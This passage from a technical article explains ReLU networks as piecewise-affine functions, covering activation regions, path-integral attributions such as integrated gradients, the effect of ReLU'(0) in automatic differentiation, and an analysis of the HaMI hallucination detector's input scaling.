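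These bounds are for the weights that give the most regions, and a trained network may have far fewer. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, suggest Nⁿ as a better approximation than 2ᴺ to the number of patterns that occur in practice. They found 166 regions in a randomly initialised network with two inputs and 20 hidden units, for which Nⁿ is 400 and 2ᴺ is more than a million. Even so, they report that a network with a few hundred units can have between 10⁵ and 10⁶ regions within a specified set of inputs, and that no known method gives an accurate number without listing them. According to *Hyperlyve* (2026), counting the regions exactly is #P-complete even for one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as the well-known NP-hard problems.

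### Listing all the formulas

Vincent and Schwager's method starts in one region and works outwards. It solves linear programs, which optimise a linear function under linear inequalities, to find which of the region's inequalities form its faces. Crossing a face switches one or more units and leads to the neighbouring region, and the method repeats this until the regions fill the space. A search for an unsafe input can stop as soon as it finds one. Their largest example, a system that steers an aircraft on a runway from camera images, has about 100,000 regions.

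*Hyperlyve* and *AffineLens* (2026) go through the network layer by layer instead. Each region of a layer lies inside exactly one region of the previous layer, so the regions form a tree. In the small network, the first layer produces four regions, and the second splits one of them in two. *Hyperlyve* processes the branches in parallel. *AffineLens* and *Expressivity Saturation* list only the regions within a bounded part of the input space, which keeps the work manageable.

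### Reading out the formula at one input

A single prediction can be explained without listing every region. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, run the network on one input, record which units are on, and multiply the masked weight matrices together. This takes one mask and one matrix multiplication per layer, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. Automatic differentiation gives the same result away from kinks. The coefficients are the entries of the gradient, and the constant is the output minus the gradient's dot product with the input.

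Barua and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, using networks with one to three hidden layers and at most 28 hidden units. The formulas reproduced every prediction, as is mathematically guaranteed. Each formula covers only one region of the input space. For a dataset of spam emails, the training examples fell into 195 regions with one hidden layer and 1,981 with three. In the three-layer network, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training example. For fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, there was almost one region per image, so nearly every image had its own formula.

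To reduce this fragmentation, Barua and colleagues also placed convolutional layers in front of the classifier and applied the method only to the classifier. The number of regions on MNIST fell by 50 to 67%. But the resulting formulas are in terms of 128 learned features instead of pixels, because the analysis excludes the convolutional layers, even though they are also piecewise affine.

Barua and colleagues propose using the local formula for exact "what-if" predictions of the output after a developer changes an input. The predictions are exact only while the input stays in its linear region, so they estimate the distance to the nearest activation boundary by dividing each unit's sum by the length of its weight vector. This is correct for first-layer units. A later unit's weights apply to the previous layer's outputs, so the result is a distance in the space of those outputs and can be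 too large. At (2, 1) in the small network, c has the sum −1 and the weights (−2, 1), which gives a distance of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. But in terms of the original inputs, c's sum is 2 − 3x2, so its boundary is only 1/3 away. Lowering x2 by 0.4 stays within the estimated distance but switches c on, and the local formula gives 1.6 when the network's output is 1.8. Dividing instead by the length of the gradient of each unit's sum with respect to the original inputs corrects the distance.

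Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) object, in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, on different grounds: a correct local formula can hide how the network arrived at its output. In their example, the formula at (1, 4) is 5 − 2x1, which omits the second input because that input raises the output through one unit and lowers it by the same amount through another. They propose explanations that follow only some of the active units, chosen for their support of the predicted class, and report better results than competing methods on an image classifier. However, such an explanation no longer reproduces the network's output. In the example, the path they select gives x2 − x1 + 1, which equals 4 at (1, 4), where the network returns 3.

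## Writing a change in output as a sum of gradients along a path

Two inputs that someone wants to compare usually lie in different activation regions, where the network follows different affine formulas. To connect them, we can follow the output along the straight line between the inputs. Write x0 for the starting input, which is a whole list of numbers (unlike the single coordinates x1 and x2), and d for the displacement to the other input. Then define

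g(t) = F(x0 + t·d), for t from 0 to 1

The change to explain, F(x0 + d) − F(x0), is g(1) − g(0). However many inputs the network has, g depends only on t.

### The output along a line

The map from t to x0 + t·d is affine and F is CPWA, so their composition g is CPWA too. In one variable, polyhedra are intervals, so the graph of g consists of finitely many straight segments joined end to end. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call g a linear restriction of F and describe it by listing the points where the segments meet.

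These segments come from the activation regions. Each region is convex, so the values of t with a given activation pattern form a single interval, which may be empty or a single point. There are finitely many patterns, so there are finitely many intervals.

A single unit can still be on during more than one stretch of the path. For example, suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second computes ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), which equals ReLU(|x| − 1). As x goes from −2 to 2, the second-layer unit is on, then off, then on again. The full pattern doesn't repeat, because ReLU(−x) is on during the first stretch and ReLU(x) is on during the last.

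We can also bound the number of stretches. Each first-layer sum is affine in t, so it changes sign at most once, and m units cut the line into at most m + 1 stretches. Within each stretch, the second layer's sums are affine in t, so its m units cut the stretch into at most m + 1 smaller ones. After l layers there are at most (m + 1)ˡ stretches. Sotoudeh and Thakur's bound also grows as mˡ for a fixed number of layers, whereas m units in one layer have 2ᵐ conceivable patterns. They also found that in practice most units stay in the same state along a line, which keeps the number of stretches manageable.

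### Adding up the stretches

Let 0 = τ₀ < τ₁ < ⋯ < τ_M = 1 be the endpoints of the stretches. On the m-th stretch the network follows some formula a_m · x + b_m, and substituting x0 + t·d for x gives

g(t) = (a_m · d)t + (a_m · x0 + b_m)

The slope a_m · d is the local sensitivity in the direction d. The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the change in a function with the integral of its slope. Here the slope is constant, so the integral is slope times length:

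g(τ_m) − g(τ_(m−1)) = (τ_m − τ_(m−1)) (a_m · d)

Now add these equations for all M stretches. The left-hand sides give

[g(τ₁) − g(τ₀)] + [g(τ₂) − g(τ₁)] + ⋯ + [g(τ_M) − g(τ_(M−1))] = g(1) − g(0)

Every value at an interior endpoint appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel because g is continuous: the formula to the left of τ₁ and the formula to its right give the same value there. If the output jumped at τ₁, the two values would differ and the sum of slopes would leave out the jump. With continuity, the result is

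F(x0 + d) − F(x0) = Σ (τ_m − τ_(m−1)) (a_m · d)

If F has a gradient along the stretch, that gradient is a_m, and the sum is the same as the integral

∫₀¹ ∇F(x0 + t·d) · d dt

where ∇F is the gradient. The gradient may not exist at the endpoints of the stretches, but finitely many points have no effect on an integral.

The integral formula, unlike the sum, requires F to have a gradient at almost every point of the path, meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero. This assumption fails if the line runs inside a kink for a whole stretch. The output still has a slope along the line there, but F has no gradient to put into the integral. Fujikawa and Sato also prove the identity stretch by stretch, applying the chain rule at the points where F has a gradient, but they do not state that such points must make up almost the whole path.

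The lengths τ_m − τ_(m−1) add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the values a_m · d. Each value is the gradient times the displacement, which would be the change in output if the m-th formula held along the entire line. Its weight is the fraction of the line on which that formula holds.

### The small network from (0, 0) to (2, 1)

For the small network, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (2t, t). The sum inside a1 is 3t − 1, so a1 switches on at t = 1/3. The sum inside a2 is 3t, so a2 is on for every t above 0. Until t = 1/3, unit c receives only a2 and is on. After that it receives

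3t − 2(3t − 1) = 2 − 3t

and switches off at t = 2/3. This gives three stretches:

| Stretch of t | Units on | Gradient | Slope, gradient · (2, 1) | Slope × length | F at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | a2, c | (2, −1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | a1, a2, c | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 1 | a1, a2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 2, the true change in output. Using the gradient at the input alone gave a predicted change of 3, and using the gradient at the halfway point gave 0. Each gradient gives the correct rate of change in the third of the line that contains its point. In the middle third, the output stays flat because a1 rises at a rate of 3 while c falls at the same rate. The baseline lies on a kink where all units are off, but that pattern occurs only at t = 0, so it contributes nothing to the sum.

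Sotoudeh and Thakur use a line with an everyday meaning as their example. A toy network takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and an extra premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady growth in between. The displacement is (10, 20). The sum inside the score's unit rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. From then on the score has a slope of −17 + 20 = 3, so it rises by (2/3)·3 = 2. The premium starts at 4, falls with a slope of −6 and reaches 0 two thirds of the way along, so it changes by −4. Using only the gradient at age 20 would give no change in the score and a fall of 6 in the premium.

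The gradient can change along a straight segment of the graph of g. For example, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) is 0 everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but its gradient changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1) at the origin, where both units switch on. Both gradients give a slope of 0 along this line, so the total change in output is unaffected, but the gradient affects how that change is divided among the inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also require a constant gradient on each stretch when they compute Integrated Gradients.

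### Why a gradient almost everywhere is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues state the identity for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, object that these conditions are too weak and give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This function equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining parts, and so on. It is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its flat stretches have a total length of 1, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere and the integral of the slope is 0 rather than 1.

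ReLU networks cannot behave like the staircase because they have finitely many pieces. The staircase has infinitely many flat stretches, and the changes across them sum to zero even though the staircase rises. The objection therefore applies to the theorem's general statement, but not to its use for ReLU networks on a straight line.

Lerma and Lucas repair the general statement with Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some fixed number K satisfies

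|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

for all x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The staircase fails this condition, since it has rises of 1/2ⁿ across intervals of length 1/3ⁿ, and the ratio (3/2)ⁿ grows without limit.

The sum along a line shows that every CPWA function is Lipschitz continuous. Each slope a_m · d has absolute value at most ‖a_m‖‖d‖, and the lengths of the stretches add up to 1, so the output changes by at most K‖d‖, where K is the largest ‖a_m‖ among all the formulas. In the small network the longest gradients are (2, −1) and (1, −2), so K = √5 ≈ 2.24.

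### Curved paths

Some attribution methods follow a curved path x(t) instead of a line. The output along a curve need not be affine on each stretch, because the direction of travel can change while the gradient stays the same. A curve can also cross the same boundary many times. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics* (Gonon, Brisebarre et al., 2024) gives a family of functions that includes t³ sin(1/t), which has a continuous derivative but crosses zero infinitely often near t = 0. Along the path (t, t³ sin(1/t)), the unit ReLU(x2) therefore switches infinitely often, so no finite list of stretches covers the path.

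Gonon and colleagues face this problem when they hold the input fixed and vary the network's weights. They avoid it by choosing an analytic path, one that a power series describes near every point. The same choice works for a path of inputs. Every boundary between pieces lies on one of finitely many hyperplanes p · x = q. If x(t) is analytic, so is p · x(t) − q, and an analytic function on a closed interval is either zero throughout or zero at finitely many points. The path then has finitely many stretches, and the cancellation argument applies as before.

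Lipschitz continuity removes the need to count stretches. Lerma and Lucas assume that F is Lipschitz continuous, that the path has a continuous derivative x′(t), and that F has a gradient at x(t) for almost every t. They then prove

F(x(1)) − F(x(0)) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x(t)) · x′(t) dt

The path is Lipschitz continuous because its derivative x′(t) is continuous, and therefore bounded, on the closed interval from 0 to 1. The output along the path, F(x(t)), is also Lipschitz continuous because it is a composition of two Lipschitz continuous functions. For such a function of one variable, the integral of the slope equals the total change, even if there are infinitely many breakpoints. The chain rule gives the slope as ∇F(x(t)) · x′(t) wherever F has a gradient.

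The last assumption is necessary. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz continuous function has a gradient at almost every point of the input space, but a path has no volume in that space and can lie entirely in the set of points where the gradient doesn't exist. Lerma and Lucas give the example of max(x, y), which has no gradient anywhere on the line x = y.

The path (2t, t²) illustrates the formula on the small network. It curves from (0, 0) to (2, 1), with derivative (2, 2t). Unit a1 now switches on at t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, and c switches off at t = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. On the three stretches, the output's slopes with respect to t are 4 − 2t, 2 − 4t and 2 + 2t, and their integrals are about 1.49, −0.19 and 0.70. The total is again 2, although the stretches on the straight line contributed 1, 0 and 1.

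### A detector that scales its inputs

HaMI, the detector of false statements by language models, is a case where every point on the line can be of interest. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, designed it because a false response is often wrong in only a few words, while the available label (hallucinated or correct) covers the whole response. A small network therefore scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) from the language model's internal activations. The response's score is the mean of its k highest token scores, where k is a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one, so a response of 25 tokens has a k of 3.

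HaMI scales a token's activations h by 1 + p, where p = λP. Niu and colleagues set λ to 1. They tried three measures for P and by default use the share of sampled responses that agree in meaning, because it gives the best average detection of false responses. The scaling moves the activations in a straight line from h to (1 + p)h. The line's direction is h, so the output's slope at p = 0 is the gradient multiplied by the input and summed over the inputs.

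At inference, batch normalisation is affine. The sum inside the j-th hidden unit therefore has the form

(1 + p)r_j + e_j

where r_j depends on the token's activations and e_j collects the bias and the normalisation constants. This sum is affine in p, so each unit switches at most once as p grows. If every e_j were zero, no unit would switch at all, because multiplying a number by 1 + p does not change its sign.

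Let w_j be the weight of unit j in the token's score. While the pattern stays fixed, the score has the slope Σ w_j r_j, summed over the units that are on. Fujikawa and Sato write C for minus this slope, so that a positive C means that scaling lowers the score:

z(p) = z(0) − pC

### Averaging the top k scores

The response's score is the mean of its k highest token scores, which adds another source of breakpoints because tokens can enter or leave the top k as p grows. This mean is still a CPWA function of the token scores, because the sum of the k highest scores is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each set of k tokens (2,300 sets for 25 tokens and k = 3).

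A set determines the maximum wherever its sum is at least as large as every other set's sum. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the scores, so together they define a polyhedron. When one token replaces another in the top k, their scores are equal at that point, so the mean does not jump.

The response's score Z(p) is therefore continuous and piecewise affine in p, and the change from p = 0 is the integral of its slope. Fujikawa and Sato define the averaged sensitivity as

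C̄(p) = −(1/p) ∫₀ᵖ Z′(q) dq

which gives

Z(p) = Z(0) − p·C̄(p)

This has the same form as the formula for a fixed pattern, but it remains exact when units switch or tokens change places.

For example, suppose k = 1 and a response has two tokens with the scores 3 − 2p and 2.5 − p. The first token has the higher score until p = 0.5, and the second has it afterwards. The sensitivity at p = 0 is 2, so the fixed-pattern formula predicts that Z falls from 3 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, but it falls only to 1.5. The averaged sensitivity is 0.5·2 + 0.5·1 = 1.5, which gives the correct final value, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

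### When scaling widens the margin

Fujikawa and Sato use the sensitivity to explain why scaling helps HaMI. They define a response's margin as its score if it is hallucinated and the negative of its score if it is correct, so a larger margin means the response is correctly classified with more confidence. When C̄ is positive, scaling lowers scores, which increases the margins of correct responses and reduces those of hallucinated ones.

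The score of each response falls by λP·C̄. The average margin therefore rises if the falls among correct responses add up to more than the falls among hallucinated ones. Let N₋ and N₊ be the numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, and let γ be the mean of P·C̄ among correct responses divided by its mean among hallucinated responses. If both means are positive, the average margin rises exactly when

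N₋/N₊ > 1/γ

To test this condition without assuming fixed patterns, Fujikawa and Sato divided the interval from 0 to p into 1,000 equal steps and computed the slope at each, using three language models and four benchmarks of short questions. On the test data, 1/γ was between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.38 to 0.49 under the fixed-pattern formula. On the training data, it was between 0.35 and 0.52, compared with 0.37 to 0.49. The two values never differed by more than 0.03 for the same model and benchmark. Switching therefore had little effect on these class averages, although it could still matter for individual responses.

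The condition held in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest ratio of correct to hallucinated responses was 0.52, for LLaMA-3.1-8B on the SQuAD benchmark, where the threshold on the test data was 0.38. The condition may not hold on other data. On LongFact, a benchmark of long answers, the same model's test set contained 244 correct and 1,171 hallucinated responses at the shorter length limit, a ratio of 0.21. The condition would fail there if the threshold were close to its values on the short questions.

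Much of γ comes from P. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on the TriviaQA test set, P averaged 0.926 for correct responses and 0.451 for hallucinated ones. If the detector's sensitivity were the same for all responses, γ would be 0.926/0.451 ≈ 2.05. The measured value was 2.49, so differences in sensitivity account for the rest.

A wider average margin also does not imply better detection. The standard measure of detection, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If scaling lowered every score by 1, the AUC would stay the same, but with four correct responses for every hallucinated one, the average margin would rise by (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The value of γ is more relevant. It was well above 1 throughout, so scaling lowered the scores of correct responses more on average than those of hallucinated ones, and moved the two class means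 apart whatever the class ratio.

Scaling did improve detection in practice. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the AUC averaged over the four benchmarks was 0.877 with scaling and 0.825 without it. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, it was 0.885 with scaling and 0.876 without it. But these figures compare detectors trained separately with and without scaling. The margin condition concerns a single trained detector whose inputs are scaled or left alone, so it cannot account for differences in what the detectors learned during training.

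### What the integral adds to two forward passes

The averaged sensitivity has a much simpler expression. Rearranging Z(p) = Z(0) − p·C̄(p) gives

C̄(p) = (Z(0) − Z(p))/p

This is a difference quotient, the change in the score divided by the change in p. Running the detector once on the original activations and once on the scaled ones gives its exact value, up to rounding. The 1,000 gradient calculations take far more computation and only approximate the same number.

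The difference quotient also makes the formula for Z(p) true for any function, even one that jumps. Continuity and finitely many pieces are needed only to show that this quotient is the average of the local sensitivities. Similarly, p·C̄(p) is the fall in a response's score, so the margin condition with averaged sensitivities only restates that the average margin went up. The measurements confirm this increase but do not test a separate prediction.

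Dividing the integral into parts gives more information than the total change in output. Integrated Gradients splits each product of gradient and displacement into one term per input to get its attributions. One can also split the path, which shows where along it the output changed. In the two-token example, the score falls by 1 while the first token is on top and by 0.5 while the second is, whereas the two end values give only the total fall of 1.5.

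In other cases, the output changes along the path but is the same at both ends, so only the contributions of the separate stretches show the change. The function from the earlier example of a non-convex linear region, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)), outputs 0 at both (−1, 2) and (2, −1). Along the line from the first point to the second, its slope is 0 up to t = 1/3, then 3 up to t = 1/2, then −3 up to t = 2/3, and 0 after that. The two middle stretches therefore contribute 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0.

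## When the path runs along a kink

The output along a line can be a single straight segment even though the network has no gradient anywhere on that line. A simple example is max(x1, x2) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the point (t, t) the output is g(t) = t, so g has no breakpoints. But every point on the diagonal is a kink, because the formulas x1 and x2 meet there. Raising x1 slightly from (t, t) raises the output at a rate of 1, while lowering x1 leaves the output unchanged, because x2 is then larger. The partial derivative with respect to x1 therefore doesn't exist, and by symmetry neither does the one with respect to x2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses this example to show that the IG formula can be undefined.

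The small network has a line of this kind from (0, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), where x2 = 2x1. F equals 0 on one side of the line, with gradient (0, 0), and 2x1 − x2 on the other, with gradient (2, −1). On the line itself, F equals 0 and the gradient does not exist.

The last assumption of Lerma and Lucas's gradient theorem excludes such lines, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) includes a similar condition in its definition of a path method. Both leave open what to do when an explanation needs such a path.

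### The slope along the line

The directional derivative is the rate at which F changes as the input moves from x in a direction d:

F′(x; d) = limit of (F(x + h·d) − F(x))/h as h falls to 0 through positive values

For a CPWA function this limit always exists. The output along the ray from x has finitely many breakpoints, so it is affine for some distance beyond x, and the quotient is constant over that distance. On the path, F′(x0 + t·d; d) is the slope of g just after t. Adding up the stretches as before gives

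F(x0 + d) − F(x0) = ∫₀¹ F′(x0 + t·d; d) dt

This holds for every line, including those that run along kinks.

The difficulty is in dividing the total among the inputs. Where the gradient exists, F′(x; d) is the dot product of the gradient with d, which has one term per input. On the diagonal, it can't be written this way. The output of max(x1, x2) rises at a rate of 1 in each of the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the two separate rates add up to twice the joint one. If each input falls separately instead, both rates are 0.

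With two inputs, averaging the rates for a rise and a fall gives 1/2 per input, and these add up to the correct total of 1. The method fails with three inputs, because on the diagonal of max(x1, x2, x3) each input's average is again 1/2. The total is then 3/2, while the output's slope is still 1.

### Moving the line slightly

Another remedy is to shift the whole line by a vector u drawn uniformly from a small ball. All the kinks lie on finitely many hyperplanes p · x = q. The shifted line lies inside one of them only if p · d = 0 and p · (x0 + u) = q. For a given hyperplane, the vectors u that satisfy the second equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. With probability 1, therefore, the shifted line lies inside none of the finitely many hyperplanes. It then crosses each one at most once, so the gradient exists at all but finitely many points on the line.

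If K is the network's Lipschitz constant, shifting the path by u changes the output at each end by at most K‖u‖, and so changes the total by at most 2K‖u‖. The total approaches the correct value as the shift shrinks, but the shares may not converge. For any ε > 0, moving the diagonal by (ε, 0) puts it where x1 is larger, so x1 receives the whole change of 1. Moving it by (0, ε) gives the whole change to x2.

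Averaging over random shifts that are equally likely to fall on either side of the kink gives each input 1/2. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a related method, by Smilkov and colleagues, which adds noise to the input and averages the resulting IG attributions. The method is meant to make the attributions less erratic, but it also moves the path off any kink. A straight path lies inside a hyperplane only if both of its ends do, so moving one end is enough.

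### Smoothing the ReLU

One can also replace each ReLU with a smooth function and see what the attributions approach. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the softplus function

s_α(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz))/α

The softplus function (1/α) ln(1 + e^{αz}) exceeds ReLU(z) by at most (ln 2)/α, so it approaches the ReLU as α grows. Its derivative rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0 for every α. Replacing each ReLU with this function gives a smoothed network F_α that has a gradient everywhere, so integrated gradients (IG) is defined for it on every line.

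Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that there is an open set U on which F is differentiable and the gradient of F_α converges to the gradient of F. The points outside U have zero total volume. If almost every point of the path lies in U, the IG attributions of F_α converge to those of F. The gradients of F_α stay within a fixed bound for large α, so the proof can move the limit inside the integral.

The diagonal lies outside U, so the theorem does not apply to it, but we can calculate the attributions directly. The maximum equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). On the diagonal, the smoothed unit has derivative 1/2, so the gradient is (1/2, 1/2) for every α. Each input therefore receives an attribution of 1/2, for a total of 1.

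This answer depends on how the network is written. Since ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z), the network x2 + ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) also computes the maximum. When softplus replaces both ReLUs, the inner unit has derivative 1/2 at z = 0 and outputs (ln 2)/α, where the outer unit has derivative 2/3. The product of the two derivatives is 1/3, so smoothing this network gives the shares (1/3, 2/3) for every α.

### What automatic differentiation returns

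Software returns a number even where no gradient exists. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX set the derivative of the ReLU at zero, ReLU′(0), to 0 (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, 2021). They then multiply masks and weight matrices as usual, with a 0 in the mask for any unit whose sum is exactly 0.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) calls this product the formal gradient and proves that it equals the true gradient at almost every input. The two can still differ all along a path, because a path has zero volume. The formal gradient can be wrong even where a true gradient exists. In the paper's example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both masks are 0, so the formal gradient is 0.

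On any straight line, though, the computed gradients still add up to the exact change in output, whatever number s the library uses for ReLU′(0). The proof is by induction over the layers. For any quantity q inside the network, let q(t) be its value along the line and let v_q(t) be the vector of partial derivatives that the library computes for it. The claim is that

v_q(t) · d = q′(t)

at all but finitely many t.

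For the input xᵢ, the vector has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so its dot product with d is dᵢ, the rate at which xᵢ changes along the line. If the claim holds for several quantities, it also holds for a weighted sum of them plus a bias, because the same weights apply to both sides of the equation.

Now let u be the sum inside a unit, and suppose the claim holds for u. The library multiplies v_u by 1 where u is positive, by 0 where u is negative, and by s where u = 0, so the dot product with d is u′, 0 or s·u′ respectively. The first two are the slopes of ReLU(u) where u is positive or negative. Since u(t) has finitely many affine pieces, each zero of u is either one of finitely many isolated points or part of an interval where u stays at 0. On such an interval u′ = 0, so s·u′ = 0 for every s. ReLU(u) also stays at 0 there, so its slope is 0 too. The claim therefore holds for the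 unit's output and, layer by layer, for the network's output. Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the exact change in the network's output.

Backpropagation, the usual algorithm, multiplies the same matrices starting from the output and gets the same result. The number s need not lie between 0 and 1, and it may differ from unit to unit. With s = 17, the computed gradient of x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) on the diagonal is (17, −16), and the attributions still sum to 1.

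In the small network, the sums inside a2 and c are both 0 along the path from (0, 0) to (1/3, 2/3). The computed gradient there is s²·(2, −1), and its dot product with the displacement (1/3, 2/3) is 0 for every s, as it should be. But the individual attributions depend on s: they are both 0 if s = 0, and 2/3 and −2/3 if s = 1.

### Conservative fields

*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) develops a general theory of this behaviour. A conservative field assigns to each input a set of vectors instead of a single gradient. Each set must be nonempty, closed and bounded. If a sequence of inputs converges to x, and vectors chosen from their sets converge to v, then v must belong to the set at x. The most important requirement is that the integral of v · x′(t) around any closed loop x(t) is 0, whichever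 vector v one picks from the set at each point. The name comes from physics, where a conservative force does no net work around a loop.

Every conservative field belongs to a function f, unique up to a constant, whose change along a path equals the integral of v · x′(t). Bolte and Pauwels prove that this is equivalent to a chain rule. At almost every t, every vector v in the set at x(t) satisfies

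d/dt f(x(t)) = v · x′(t)

At almost every point of a path, the difference between any two vectors in the same set is therefore perpendicular to the path's direction. On the diagonal, for example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (17, −16) all have dot product 1 with (1, 1).

Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation yields conservative fields for a wide class of functions that includes ReLU networks. Their result also covers curved paths on which a unit switches infinitely often. The induction above does not apply to those paths because it requires a finite number of stretches.

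With a small change, the induction works for ReLU networks on Lipschitz continuous paths. Suppose u is 0 at t and at other positions arbitrarily close to t. The difference quotients between t and those positions are all 0, so u′(t) is 0 if it exists. All other zeros of u are isolated, so there are at most countably many of them and their total length is 0. The claim then holds at almost every t, which is enough for the integral because the output along the path is Lipschitz continuous.

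### The shares depend on how the network is written

The induction guarantees only the dot product with d, and the individual attributions can take almost any value. The table gives the shares attributed to x1 and x2 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for four networks. The first three compute the maximum of x1 and x2, and the fourth computes x1.

| Network | ReLU′(0) = 0 | ReLU′(0) = 1 | Softplus |
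|---|---|---|---|
| x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x2 + ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |

With the usual setting of 0, the first two networks give opposite explanations of the same function. The IG formula depends only on the function, not on how it is written, a property called implementation invariance. On such a line, the computed version does not have this property.

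The last network is more troubling because the formula has a definite answer there. The function is x1 and its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the correct attributions are 1 and 0. A library that sets ReLU′(0) to 0 attributes the whole change to x2, which has no effect on the output. These attributions still sum to the change in output, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error.

Nor is there a value of ReLU′(0) that settles the matter. Bertoin and colleagues point out that the expression

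ReLU(x) + s·(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x)

equals ReLU(x), because the terms in brackets always cancel. A library that sets ReLU′(0) to 0 nevertheless returns s as its derivative at x = 0. A programmer can therefore obtain any value at the kink by adding an expression that is always 0.

### Where such lines occur

The choice of ReLU′(0) can affect the attributions only if some unit's sum u stays at 0 over a stretch of the path while the contributions of individual inputs to its rate of change cancel exactly without all being 0. For a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b, this means that w · d = 0 and w · x0 + b = 0, although some of the products wᵢdᵢ are nonzero. Weights drawn from a continuous random distribution satisfy such equations with probability 0. Dirksen and colleagues cite a related result for whole networks with random Gaussian weights: at any fixed nonzero input, the gradient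 exists and equals the formal gradient with probability 1.

Tied inputs can produce the cancellation by design. Suppose two neighbouring patches of a photograph are identical, as they may be in an evenly coloured sky, and the baseline is black. The patches then remain identical at every point of the line. A convolution applies the same weights to both, so its outputs for them are identical too. If max pooling compares those outputs and no other value in the group is larger, they tie along the whole path. The library's rule for ties then determines how the patches divide their joint share.

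A baseline of zeros also makes it common for a unit's sum to be exactly 0, but this is often harmless. If a unit has no bias and takes input only from pixels that are black in both the photograph and the baseline, its sum is 0 along the whole path. Those pixels have a displacement of 0, so their attributions are 0 whatever derivative the library returns at the kink. Similarly, in the region of the small network where a1 and a2 are both off, c receives exactly 0 but contributes nothing to the gradient, because its inputs are constant there.

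In a network with no biases, a unit whose sum is exactly 0 at the input has a sum of 0 along the whole line from a baseline of zeros. This is because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every unit's sum by the same number. For the same reason, as Dirksen and colleagues note, the formal gradient is constant along each ray from the origin. If no unit's sum is 0 at the input, the network's gradient is the same along the whole line except at the baseline, and IG reduces to gradient times input.

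Rounding can create further zeros. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and batches of data, setting ReLU′(0) to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The two would stay identical with probability 1 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they began to diverge at step 65, when the sum inside one unit came out as exactly 0. The team also drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. The choice between 0 and 1 changed the computed gradient for at least one MNIST image in every draw at 16 bits, in 40% of draws at 32 bits and in none at 64 bits.

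These gradients are with respect to the weights, but the same rounding affects gradients with respect to the inputs. When rounding sets a nonzero sum to 0, the sum's true rate of change may not be 0, so the induction doesn't apply and even the total can be wrong. The error comes only from the part of the path where the sum rounds to 0, which is usually very short.

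## Dividing the change among the inputs

Along a path x(t), the dot product of the gradient with x′(t) has one term per input. Integrating each term separately gives

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x(t)) · xᵢ′(t) dt

where Aᵢ is the attribution of input i. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method of this form a path method. On the straight line from the baseline, xᵢ′(t) is the constant displacement of input i, and the formula reduces to IG.

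### Four divisions of the same change

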